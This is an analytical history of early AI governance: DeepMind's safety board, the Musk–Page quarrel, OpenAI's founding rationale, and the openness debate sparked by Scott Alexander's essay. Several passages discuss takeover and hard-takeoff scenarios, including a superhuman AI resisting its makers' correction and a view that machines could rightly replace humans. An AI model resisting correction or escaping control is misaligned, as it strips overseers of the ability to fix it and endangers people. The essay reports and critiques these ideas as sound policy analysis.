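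Fewer developers should also find it easier to agree on restraint, because two laboratories have only one relationship to manage, while ten have 45. Hassabis hoped to put the best people on a single team, so that no agreement between laboratories would be necessary. The history of chatbots partly supports the argument. According to the LessWrong reviewer, AI companies were fairly cautious about releasing new models until OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in 2022, after a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Mallaby concludes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers took to ChatGPT. But there were only a few leading laboratories even then, so having few developers was not enough to ensure restraint.

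Mallaby argued to Axios that a rich parent company can also protect a laboratory from having to sell products early. Axios reported in *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) that Google's cash had let DeepMind's scientists do basic research without worrying much about revenue. Hassabis told Axios he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about things like advertising. OpenAI, which was testing advertisements, projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026.

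However, this patience depended on DeepMind's owner. In 2019 Hodson found that AI researchers were privately wondering whether Alphabet's chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, would cut DeepMind's budget, as she had with other loss-making projects. Page protected DeepMind, and had said early in his career that he built Google solely to found an AI company.

Page also defended companies in general as agents of public good. The Hong Kong outlet am730 (2026) reports his remark that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. Page explained the idea in an interview at the TED conference in March 2014, two months after Google bought DeepMind. Musk wanted to send people to Mars as a backup for humanity, and Page thought a company pursuing such a goal was doing philanthropic work. The argument was reasonable for AI in 2014, when no charity could have matched Google's hardware. But a company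 also answers to shareholders, and its founders may have unusual ideas about what is good for the public.

### The quarrel between Musk and Page

Musk and Page had been friends for more than a decade, and Musk sometimes slept on Page's sofa. In July 2015 Page went to Musk's 44th birthday party at a resort in California's Napa Valley. After dinner on the first night, the two men argued about AI beside a fire pit while other guests gathered to listen.

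Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two people who were at the party, give the fullest account. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. The physicist Max Tegmark had already described the argument in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), where he portrays Page as believing that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

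Musk told the story under oath in April 2026, when he testified in Oakland, California, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* (2026), he said that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, quotes him telling the court that OpenAI existed because of Page's insult.

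The evidence for the insult is good, since the story was in print long before the trial and does not depend on Musk alone. There is much less evidence that Page would have accepted human extinction. In the account by Metz and colleagues, he talks about merging with machines and about competition, which is alarming but is a different claim. As the plaintiff, Musk also needed to show that he had founded OpenAI for unselfish reasons. The jury rejected his suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it did not have to decide what Page had said eleven years earlier.

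The position attributed to Page rests on a serious argument. If a digital mind could think and feel as much as a person does, it would be hard to justify caring less about it merely because it ran on silicon. But this does not show that people should accept their own replacement. Nobody knows whether such machines would feel anything, and winning a competition for resources would show only that a machine was good at competing for them. Someone could also care about digital minds and think it wrong to let them kill people already alive.

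Page's position as head of the company matters most for the question of control. The case for one leader assumes that the leader is careful about the right things. If the person at the top does not much mind whether humans or machines inherit the world, a long lead and patient funding make the danger worse. Musk later made roughly this argument in a 2023 interview quoted by Fortune (2023), saying that Google had had "probably two-thirds of all the AI researchers in the world" and nearly unlimited money and compute, while Page did not care about safety. At the trial he claimed that Google had had all the money, computers and talent, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Both statements exaggerate Google's lead over its competitors, but the worry about Page does not depend on the exact size of that lead.

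Musk's later conduct weakens his side of the argument. He founded xAI, a for-profit AI company. When a lawyer asked him at the trial why it was not a charity, he gave an answer that Page could also have given, that "for profit companies can be socially beneficial".

### The meeting at SpaceX

DeepMind's safety board first met on 14 August 2015, about a month after the quarrel, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at his rocket company, SpaceX. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to three people familiar with the meeting, report that Musk and Page both attended. Mallaby writes that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman was also there. DeepMind presented its plans at the meeting. It did not publish a list of board members, but according to Hodson's source, its three founders were on the board.

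The board's formal job was to control AGI once DeepMind had built it. In 2015 DeepMind had a program that played Atari games, so the board had nothing to rule on. When The Guardian asked Hassabis about the board at a press conference in January 2016, he said its purpose for the time being was to educate the members and bring everyone up to speed, and that nothing major had happened that was worth announcing. A spokesperson later defended his answer, saying that outside experts needed a lot of time to learn the state of the art.

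Two months before the meeting, Suleyman had told Mizroch that talk of existential risk was a distraction from "the core ethics and safety issues". Yet according to the LessWrong reviewer, Suleyman had pressed Google hardest for the board. He thought of AI as a powerful tool that people would direct and limit, like a tractor, while Musk expected machines that might kill everyone. With such different ideas of the danger, the board's members would probably have struggled to agree on rules even if they had trusted each other.

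They had little reason to trust each other. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that in May 2015, almost three months before the SpaceX meeting, Altman wrote to Musk that it would be good for someone other than Google to build AI first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. A few weeks after the birthday party, Musk dined with Altman and several researchers, and the dinner led to OpenAI. By 20 November, 14 weeks after the meeting, Altman was proposing, in an email that OpenAI later published, a board for the new laboratory that would include Musk. The laboratory would need the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity, much like the oversight DeepMind had asked for.

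Mallaby writes that Hassabis was furious. In his account, Musk and Hoffman, who both supported OpenAI, accepted an invitation given in good faith, listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they had heard to "double-cross him". On an ordinary company board, a director who was planning a competitor would have to disclose it and probably resign. It is unclear whether Musk gained much from what he heard. He had been an investor in DeepMind and already knew Hassabis well, and his disagreement with Page gave him a motive unrelated to DeepMind's technical plans. Still, he should not have been on the board while discussing a rival laboratory.

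Better rules on conflicts of interest would have dealt with Musk, but suitable board members would still have been hard to find. To judge a laboratory's plans, a board needs members who understand AI and know what the laboratory is doing. In 2015 there were few such people outside the large companies, and many of those who cared enough to serve might also have wanted to build AI themselves.

The friendship between Musk and Page ended too, though accounts differ on when. Metz and colleagues say the two men stopped speaking soon after the party. Musk testified that Page cut him off after he recruited Sutskever from Google to OpenAI, which would put the break at the end of 2015.

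People who wanted one careful leader in AI saw the founding of OpenAI as a disaster. Mallaby thinks a race was probably inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer doubts this, pointing out that hostile countries have cooperated on nuclear weapons. In July 2026, Musk conceded that his effort to stop one company from dominating AI may have backfired (The News International, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, 2026).

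### What became of the conditions

DeepMind is still in London. The other two conditions did much worse.

The founders repeatedly said that the board's members would be named. Suleyman told Mizroch in June 2015 that Google would make the membership public "in due course". He said he had argued to Page for openness, but added that "fundamentally we remain a corporation". *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (pbokelly blog, 2016) quotes an article in which Hassabis described a board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople and expected to disclose their names "shortly". In January 2017 The Guardian still could not get DeepMind to name a member. Later that year Suleyman said the board dealt with questions about AGI, which he thought was 10 to 30 years away, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* (2017).

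In The Guardian, Bostrom defended the silence about the board, arguing that a board concerned with long-term issues should be good rather than quick. That is a poor reason for keeping the members' names secret, though it might excuse slow decisions. Lucid.AI, a much smaller company in Texas, had named all six members of its ethics board, and Google had held open meetings of a panel on the European "right to be forgotten". DeepMind's founders evidently didn't think the board was enough, because they spent years negotiating with Google for more independence.

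Bryson (2018), an AI researcher, called the ban on military work a red herring. She argued that murder kills five times as many people as war, and that many military officers are serious advocates of peace. A laboratory could follow such a ban and still do a great deal of harm, for example by selling arms to paramilitaries.

The ban also covered only DeepMind's technology, not the rest of Google. In 2018 Google's staff learned that the company was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI. Fortune (2018) reported that Sergey Brin, Google's other co-founder, told employees it was better for the world if militaries worked with Google and not only with traditional defence contractors. After staff protests, Google published AI principles in June 2018, in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

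This promise was broader than DeepMind's condition but easier to undo, since Google had made it to nobody in particular. In 2023 Google ended DeepMind's separation from the rest of the company by merging it with Google Brain. In May 2024 nearly 200 of the merged laboratory's employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts.

In February 2025 Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced the revised principles in a blog post. They argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. Many people honestly changed their minds about military use of AI after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But Hassabis had made a ban on military use a condition of selling his company, and he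 was now helping to explain why Google no longer ruled it out.

Google and DeepMind never published the sale contract, so outsiders can't tell whether the original ban lapsed, was waived or is still formally in force. The ban would be difficult to enforce in any case, because Google owns DeepMind, and a subsidiary is unlikely to sue its parent. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security.

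## OpenAI's founding and the case for spreading AI widely

While Musk was on DeepMind's safety board, he and Altman were planning a laboratory to keep Google from being the sole owner of AGI. Between May and December 2015, the plan grew from a short email into OpenAI. The founders also argued publicly that AI would be safest if a great many people had it. The plan never fit this argument very well, because somebody would still have to build the AI and decide when to release it.

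Most of what outsiders know about those months comes from private emails that became public because the founders fell out and went to court. OpenAI published a first batch in March 2024, days after Musk sued (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*), and a second that December. Others became exhibits at the 2026 trial, and *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field) describes them one by one.

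Both sides chose what to publish, which affects the story. For November 2015, OpenAI quotes only an exchange in which Musk doubted the non-profit structure and thought a standard company "with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. But in another email that month, later a trial exhibit, he wanted an "independent, pure play 501c3", the American legal term for a charity. He had either changed his mind or not yet made it up, so either email alone would be misleading about his views.

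### From an email to a launch

On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk to say that he had been considering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He concluded that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first, and believed he could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. He proposed that the technology belong to the world through some sort of non-profit, while the staff earned what they might at a successful start-up. He added that the project would obviously comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it.

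On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The mission was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare building that belonged to Y Combinator, his start-up investment firm. They would receive a salary and shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Altman hoped this would remove some of the conflict between making money and being careful. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

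By November they were discussing names. Field reports that Musk suggested "Freemind", which he thought conveyed the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Altman proposed a name related to the computer scientist Alan Turing. Musk liked that idea but wanted to avoid association with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, because it sounded too much like replacing humans.

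On 8 December Musk and Altman traded drafts of the announcement's opening paragraphs, which appear in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Musk wanted to ensure that the power of digital intelligence was "not overly concentrated", and Altman wrote that it should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few".

The founders dropped that warning from the final text and kept the positive half of the idea. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the statement on the day of the launch, 11 December. Brockman, Sutskever and their colleagues wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". They said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. The launch coincided with that year's NIPS conference, the annual event where Hinton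 had auctioned his company three years before.

### The argument, step by step

None of the founders set the case out formally. Put together from the emails, the launch statement and an interview that Musk and Altman gave to the journalist Steven Levy, it runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can stop people from developing advanced AI.
2. If nothing changes, a single company, probably Google, will get there first.
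3. A single holder of such a technology is dangerous, whatever its intentions.
4. Many holders of AI of similar strength would keep one another in check.
5. So a non-profit should build advanced AI and spread it widely.

Altman gave no reasons for thinking that AI was unstoppable, though there were some good ones. Several rich companies were competing for the same researchers, who published their methods. That made it very likely that AI would advance with or without Altman and Musk. It was much weaker evidence that governments couldn't slow AI down, since none had seriously tried.

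The June plan also mentions a letter calling for regulation of the industry, so Altman evidently thought rules were worth having. He wanted to release the letter once his own laboratory in that industry was under way, with a message about what constraints the world needed "now that we are doing this".

The claim that one company would win had less support. Levy (2015), in the introduction to his interview *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers*, described Google, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and even Toyota scrambling to hire researchers. Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk* described the field's leaders as internet companies with huge computing infrastructure, such as Google and Facebook, or universities such as MIT and Stanford. The figures on pay and published papers also suggest that the field had several strong competitors.

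In February 2016 Musk told his colleagues that, given DeepMind's resources, the chance of it "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. He said he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. That rule makes his 10 percent hard to take as a neutral forecast, though it may be sensible in business.

Sutskever's reply the same day was more measured. He listed several unsolved problems, including learning without labelled examples and transferring knowledge between tasks, and said that the field still lacked key ideas. If he was right, those ideas could have come from almost anywhere, and Google's lead in hardware would have mattered less.

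The argument that a single owner of advanced AI would be dangerous had better support, though it came from political history and not from anything known about AI. People with unchecked power often abuse it, and a well-meaning owner can be replaced by a worse one. Musk was worried about DeepMind in particular. He wrote in the same month that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This was an unfriendly reading of Hassabis, who wanted one careful team to lead the field, but a team with a long enough lead would have had that kind of power even if it didn't want it.

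The words "whatever its intentions" make the premise also apply to the founders. Brockman and Sutskever used the premise against Musk in 2017, when he sought control of OpenAI.

### How many actors might check one another

The idea that many AIs would restrain each other was the most original part of the case. Altman explained it in his interview with Levy, which the electronics magazine Elektor quotes at length. He said people are protected from a "Dr. Evil" because most humans are good and can collectively contain the bad ones. He thought it far more likely that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor than that a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else would turn out well.

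Brockman gave a more careful version of this argument in March 2016, when a fact checker for Wired asked whether OpenAI believed in putting the most sophisticated AI into as many hands as possible. He suggested that a large number of roughly equal agents could restrain a single malicious one, and added that OpenAI did not claim to have everything worked out.

Some simple arithmetic shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that each holder of powerful AI has a 5 percent chance of being malicious, independently of the others (the figure is invented). With a single holder, there is a 5 percent chance that a malicious party has all the power. With 20 equal holders, the chance that at least one is malicious is

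$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

but that holder has only a twentieth of the power, and most of the other 19 will probably oppose it. With 100 holders, at least one villain is nearly certain, with a hundredth of the power.

Spreading AI therefore replaces a small chance of one very powerful villain with a large chance of several weak ones. This is safer if a villain has to overpower everyone else to do serious harm, but more dangerous if a hundredth of the power is enough, for example to design a disease that spreads before anyone can respond. In 2015 nobody knew which kind of harm advanced AI would make easier. The people who have AI also have to stay about equally strong, and a critic pointed out within a week of the launch that they would not in a hard takeoff.

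Altman's comparison with human society also leaves out institutions. Besides outnumbering criminals, people rely on police, courts and armies to contain them. These are far stronger than any individual, and people have spent centuries working out how to keep them under control. A world of roughly equal AIs with nothing above them would be more like relations between countries, which deter one another but also fight wars.

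While Altman was relying on AIs to police each other, Musk told Levy he hoped that each person would be "essentially symbiotic with AI", instead of facing a large central intelligence that was "kind of an other". He said that email, social media and phone apps already made people superhuman, and that people thought of these tools as extensions of themselves.

His example fits his argument poorly. Hundreds of millions of people did have email and social media in 2015, but many of them used services owned by Google or Facebook, which set the terms. A few firms can decide what a technology does even when everyone has access to it. OpenAI (2024) cited the free version of its product, with hundreds of millions of daily users, as evidence that it was providing broad access to powerful AI. Those users do benefit, but they don't hold AI in the sense that Altman's argument needs, because they can't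 use the product to restrain OpenAI.

Even if the first four premises are true, the conclusion needs more support. A non-profit that builds AGI before anyone else is, at that moment, the single holder that the argument warns against. The founders answered in the launch statement that the world would need a leading research institution able to put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". That is close to Hassabis's case for one careful leader, except that the leader would be OpenAI. Having no shareholders removes one reason to misuse a lead, but ambition and bad judgement would remain.

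The founders also had practical reasons for the structure. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. Brockman thought the best way to become a leading institution was to enter the field as a neutral group and talk about humanity winning instead of any one company. OpenAI paid well below what others offered, so a good cause was one of the few things it could use to win recruits over Google. None of this shows that the founders were insincere, but they needed the argument to be appealing as well as true.

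### Who would decide

Altman's plan for spreading AI began with his June proposal, under which a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar (the founder of eBay), Dustin Moskovitz (a co-founder of Facebook) and Altman. All five had made their careers in American technology. Altman suggested no way for anyone else to choose them, remove them or appeal against their decisions.

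It was a first sketch in a private email, so it would be unfair to expect detailed rules, but the unclear cases would probably have included most of the important ones. A governing board isn't needed to decide that a cure for malaria is good for the world, but people disagree about whether to sell a system to an army or release a tool that would put millions out of work.

The plan changed over the autumn. In October, Field recounts, Altman proposed a Safety Board that would begin with him and Musk and add three more members over the next year. He called it the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. The phrase suggests a missile launch, in which two officers must turn separate keys. That protects against one rash person only if the second key holder is independent, but Altman proposed to hold it himself, together with the project's main funder. Musk answered that governance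 was critical and that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

By 20 November the veto had moved to the board of directors. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would be the first directors and would elect two outsiders by majority vote, so Musk and Altman could have chosen both without Sutskever. The three original directors would still have been a majority of the five. Altman planned to have the bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and to refer to this requirement in the researchers' contracts.

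This was stricter than the June plan because it would have bound the laboratory in writing, and it would have given the staff a rule to cite. But it covered only release, so the board could veto the release of a dangerous system while the laboratory kept building it and using it internally. Each veto would leave OpenAI as the only holder of a powerful system, and the more dangerous the system, the more likely a veto would be.

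The veto can reasonably be defended, because someone who discovers how to make a weapon at home should not publish the instructions out of a commitment to equality. Brockman wrote to Wired's fact checker that OpenAI might hold back a potentially dangerous technology but would always give away the benefits of its research. His answer offered a way to reconcile the veto with the founding promise, by reading it as a promise to spread the gains from AI while a small group could keep control of the AI itself. This position is coherent, but it abandons the idea that many holders will check one another, because people who receive benefits have no power over whoever supplies them.

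The founders did not mention a veto in their public launch statement in December 2015, and the only trace of one was the word "safely". On an early page about its mission, OpenAI wrote that "in the long term" it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. The laboratory apparently did not yet have a working procedure, whatever was in its bylaws.

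The word "safely" no longer appears in the copy on OpenAI's website, which is still dated 11 December 2015 and now calls for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). Conn's copy and MIT Technology Review's report from the next day, *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), both include the word, so there is little doubt about the original. It is unclear when or why the text changed. The edit hardly helps OpenAI, which said publicly in 2024 that its mission had never required it to give AGI away, so someone may just have been tidying a clumsy phrase.

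### The billion-dollar pledge

OpenAI needed a great deal of money to be a counterweight to Google. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. On 22 November Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment, which he said was real, and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide.

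In the launch statement, the founders accordingly said that nine funders had committed a total of $1 billion: Musk, Altman, Brockman, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud business, the Indian company Infosys and Y Combinator's research arm. They expected to spend only a "tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz were not on the list.

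According to OpenAI's 2024 account, Musk donated less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. The total, around $135 million, was about a seventh of the figure announced and about half of what DeepMind spent on staff in 2017 alone.

Musk wrote in 2023 that he had donated $100 million to OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he gave a lower figure under oath in April 2026. After an OpenAI lawyer asked him several times whether he had contributed anywhere near $1 billion, he answered that "in strict monetary terms" he had given $38 million. He said he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and had begun to lose trust in the team around 2017. Altman testified that he had put in $3.75 million at the start and later given employees equity interests worth "a multiple of that", according to Bloomberg's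 *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

The $1 billion was publicly a joint commitment with no timetable, although Bloomberg describes it as Musk's own pledge. Musk promised to cover any shortfall in a private email, so it is hard to say that he broke a public promise. But he chose the figure for how it would sound, and it made OpenAI look several times richer than it turned out to be, which gave competitors who believed it a reason to hurry.

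The shortage soon led OpenAI, which wanted to keep AI out of one large company's hands, to seek discounted computing from another. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million of computing for $10 million, and OpenAI would give "input" on what Microsoft deployed in its cloud. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* recounts that Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous.

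### Whether a new rival would start a race

One could object that OpenAI would turn a possible monopoly into a race, which might be worse because close competitors are tempted to skimp on safety.

On the morning of OpenAI's launch, before the public had heard of it, Altman told Musk he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make massive counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI "to try to kill it". He said DeepMind's people had been cornering recruits at the NIPS conference, and asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each member to promise to ignore all counteroffers. Two months later, when Brockman asked how much to offer new recruits, Musk told him to go higher, because without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

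The evidence for the counteroffers is weak. Altman was repeating what someone had told him, and the only DeepMind offer in Brockman's later list of competitors' pay was $250,000, which was not massive compared with the other offers listed. The pay rise is much better documented, and it shows that two laboratories were bidding against each other from the first day. Companies had already been competing for these researchers since at least 2012, before OpenAI joined them.

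How much difference one more competitor makes depends on how many there were before. In the earlier model of developers who finish at random within 12 years, going from three developers to four cuts the average lead from 3 years to 2.4. That is a modest loss. Going from one developer to two is a much bigger change. The sole developer could have taken as long as it liked, and now has a rival that may finish first. (A fuller model would also have to say how far each developer skimps on safety as the gap narrows.)

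The founders couldn't claim both that OpenAI would do a lot of good and that it would do little harm, because the two claims relied on different descriptions of the field. If Google was about to have the field to itself, OpenAI could prevent a monopoly, but it would start a race that might not otherwise have happened. If there were already several strong competitors, OpenAI did less harm by joining them, but there was also less of a monopoly to prevent.

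Altman's answer was that AI was coming anyway, so the choice was between letting Google win the race and giving somebody better a chance to win it. Brockman wanted OpenAI to collaborate widely and to change how people in the field talked, and an open laboratory that shared its results could in principle give its rivals less to fear. The founders' answer is stronger than it may look in hindsight, because a race is probably less desperate when laboratories publish their work than when they hide it.

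But in their private emails, the founders often wrote about winning. On launch day Musk told the staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" and that OpenAI would prevail if it attracted the best people. Two months later he wanted a significant result within six to nine months, to make key researchers around the world take notice. He also seems to have had some doubts. In April 2016, when he asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for an early unit of a new supercomputer, he wrote that the goal was safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". By December he was worried that DeepMind was moving very fast, and he thought the non-profit structure might have been a mistake because it made people feel less urgency.

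Sutskever went further in July 2017, when he listed what OpenAI needed to do. The list included having the best AI results each year and locking down "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought exclusive access to a new kind of chip would put the laboratory far ahead of the competition. These goals are hard to reconcile with the hope that many actors of similar strength would keep one another in check. Within two years of the launch, at least one founder was aiming for the kind of lead that the founders had feared in Google's hands.

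OpenAI's success then produced more rivals. According to an account OpenAI published in 2024 in response to Musk's lawsuit, he left in early 2018 saying that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. Anthropic and Musk's xAI both have founders who came from OpenAI. The result is closer to the many actors Altman envisioned than to the monopoly he feared. These companies are also in a race, and Musk's concession in July 2026 that his effort may have backfired is somewhat credible because it went against his own interest.

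It is harder to say whether the same thing would have happened without OpenAI. Musk told the court, "Without me, it would not exist", and Altman had told him much the same in a February 2023 text message quoted by Fortune (2026). But other people could have founded other laboratories, and by 2015 Facebook and Baidu were already competing with Google.

AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk lost the trial because he had sued too late. During the trial, both men revisited OpenAI's original purpose. Musk testified that he had wanted to keep companies like Google from being the only ones to control AI. Asked whether it was a safety risk for an AI company to operate for profit, he said that it created "some safety risk" and agreed that this applied to xAI. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes the judge telling the lawyers, without the jury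 present, that "despite these risks" Musk was building a company in exactly the same space.

Altman told the jury that Musk "did try to kill" OpenAI by launching a competitor and trying to poach its staff, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Altman had accused DeepMind of nearly the same thing in December 2015. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the trial was a reminder of how much the future of AI still depended on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures" and their personal rivalries.

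## The dispute over publishing AI research openly

OpenAI's founders promised openness before deciding what it would cover. In his launch interview with Steven Levy, Altman said whatever OpenAI built would be open source and usable by everyone, even if it surpassed human intelligence. People could adapt it for their own purposes without sharing their changes.

Some readers took him at his word and were alarmed. The best-known objection was *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 17 December 2015, six days after the launch. Alexander argued that if OpenAI gave advanced AI away, the most careless person in the world would set the pace of its development.

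### Alexander's argument

The essay opens with an invented history in which a group of rich idealists in the 1920s fears that one nation will get the atomic bomb first and rule the world. They find a design that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from a Model T Ford engine, though a small mistake in assembly will destroy a hemisphere. To prevent a monopoly, they send instructions to every household, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

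Levy had asked whether open AI would help a "Dr. Evil". Alexander thought this was the wrong villain to worry about. He wrote that people should be relieved if anyone could control the first superintelligence, because they had no right to expect even that much. He instead described a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control, and will test his system for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and just wants to finish first.

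Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any even race. Alexander's hope had been that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him a large lead. If *L* is that lead and *s* is the extra time that safety work takes, Dr. Good finishes first only when

$$L > s$$

If Dr. Good publishes everything, *L* shrinks to the time Dr. Amoral needs to copy the work and find a machine to run it on. Alexander imagined Dr. Amoral downloading the plans onto a supercomputer he already had, which would make *L* almost zero. Dr. Good would then lose even if he did very little testing.

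The argument therefore assumes that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, since otherwise *s* would be zero and Dr. Good would lose nothing by being careful. It also assumes a hard takeoff, in which nobody has time to correct Dr. Amoral's mistake.

Alexander's evidence for a hard takeoff came mostly from evolution. He reckoned that it took 20 million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He suggested that cows might score 90, chimpanzees 99 and modern humans 100 on a scale based on evolutionary effort, so almost every difference that matters falls within the last point. Researchers who had built something as clever as a cow might then reach human level by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by multiplying that number by ten.

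The scores are made up, and the step from spears to nuclear weapons probably came more from accumulated culture than from better brains. The prediction about scale has held up better. Developers have since made AI far more capable largely by training bigger networks on more data, but this has taken years, and each tenfold increase in scale has been very expensive.

Alexander also cited Google Maps as evidence that safe AI would be harder to build. It had a simple task, years of engineering and tens of millions of users, yet it still occasionally told someone to drive off a cliff. Google could correct such faults, but a system cleverer than its makers might resist correction. He argued that people would likewise fight aliens who said they had created humans, had meant them to eat their children, and had come to fix the error. He also doubted that tests on a system with the intelligence of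 a cow would show how it would behave once it was superhuman.

### If an assumption is wrong

The two assumptions matter to different degrees, as the four possible combinations show.

| | Safe AI is harder to build | Safe AI is no harder to build |
|---|---|---|
| Hard takeoff | The least careful developer with the code decides everyone's fate | Whoever runs the code first can dominate, including Dr. Evil |
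| Slow takeoff | Careless developers cause accidents, but others have time to respond | Many AIs of similar strength coexist, as OpenAI's founders hoped |

If AI has a hard takeoff but is easy to control, openness still looks like a mistake. Alexander acknowledged that Dr. Evil would then become a real threat, because an obedient AI could become more powerful than the US military before anyone noticed. In that case, he thought OpenAI shouldn't be giving Dr. Evil its research.

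The case against openness weakens much more if takeoff is slow. Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan made the most sense in a world with many roughly equal AIs that people could adjust until they worked well. He did not consider in detail a slow takeoff in which control is hard, which is closest to what has happened so far. In that case, publishing research gives careless developers better tools, but it also lets outsiders find faults while systems are still weak enough to fix.

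He also argued that openness would bring little benefit even in a slow takeoff, because a monopoly on AI would be tolerable. Microsoft had once seemed about to take over the internet, but Apple and Google overtook it. AI would also reach the poor, because software costs almost nothing to copy. If a company became a quarter as powerful as the government, the government would step in, unless the company grew too fast for officials to react, which would be a hard takeoff.

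This is clever, but it assumes that the government remains independent of the company and doesn't want the technology for itself. Governments have often been slow to restrain companies they depend on.

### The replies

Musk told Levy that the "Dr. Evil" question was excellent and that the founders had debated it quite a bit. Their main answer was that many AIs of similar strength would restrain a bad one. Alexander replied that in a hard takeoff there would be too little time between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody controlled AI. The founders' answer also works better against malice than carelessness. Other people's AIs can oppose a villain who needs time to carry out a plan, but an accident may do its damage the first time someone runs the program.

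Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote a more detailed reply, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which argued that a hard takeoff was unlikely. He expected the first human-level AI to need computing power that only a few institutions had. To win the race, its builders would already have to be using that power efficiently, leaving little room for a sudden jump. An AI would also need knowledge, much of which it could get only by interacting with the world, which takes time.

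He also had a biological argument. In mammals' brains, signals can get from any neuron to any other in about 2.6 steps, and this figure stays the same across brains that differ ten-thousandfold in volume. To keep the paths this short, bigger brains need more connections per neuron. Hibbard gave no formula, but a standard approximation for a randomly wired network of *N* neurons, each with *k* connections, and paths of length *D* is

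$$k \approx N^{1/D}$$

With *D* at 2.6, ten times as many neurons would need about 2.4 times as many connections each, or about 24 times as many in total. Adding a zero to the number of neurons would take more connections than Alexander's picture suggests. It would still be possible, and an artificial network need not be wired like a brain.

Hibbard accepted that open code might help Dr. Evil or Dr. Amoral. He thought governments could detect a secret project by the resources it used and stop it, if the public demanded this strongly enough. This is more plausible for a project that needs a huge data centre than for one that can run on ordinary equipment, and the public may not demand it that strongly.

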